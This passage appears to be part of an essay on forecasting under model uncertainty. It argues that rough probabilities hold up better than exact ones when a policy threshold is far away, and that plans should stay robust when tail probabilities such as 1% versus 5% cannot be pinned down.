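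This reply justifies rough probabilities better than exact ones. The minister only needs to know whether the probability of the slower case is above or below 64%, and every set of weights considered here puts it well below. A forecaster can answer much of the objection by rounding to the nearest 5%, publishing the results for several sets of weights and saying which decisions would change.

The objection remains strong for extreme outcomes. In the December forecast, the chance of a record above 240 is about 5%. If the faster case had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, that chance would be about 1%. No evidence available in 2026 can show which standard deviation is right. A government whose plan depends on the difference between 1% and 5% should look for a plan that works at either figure.
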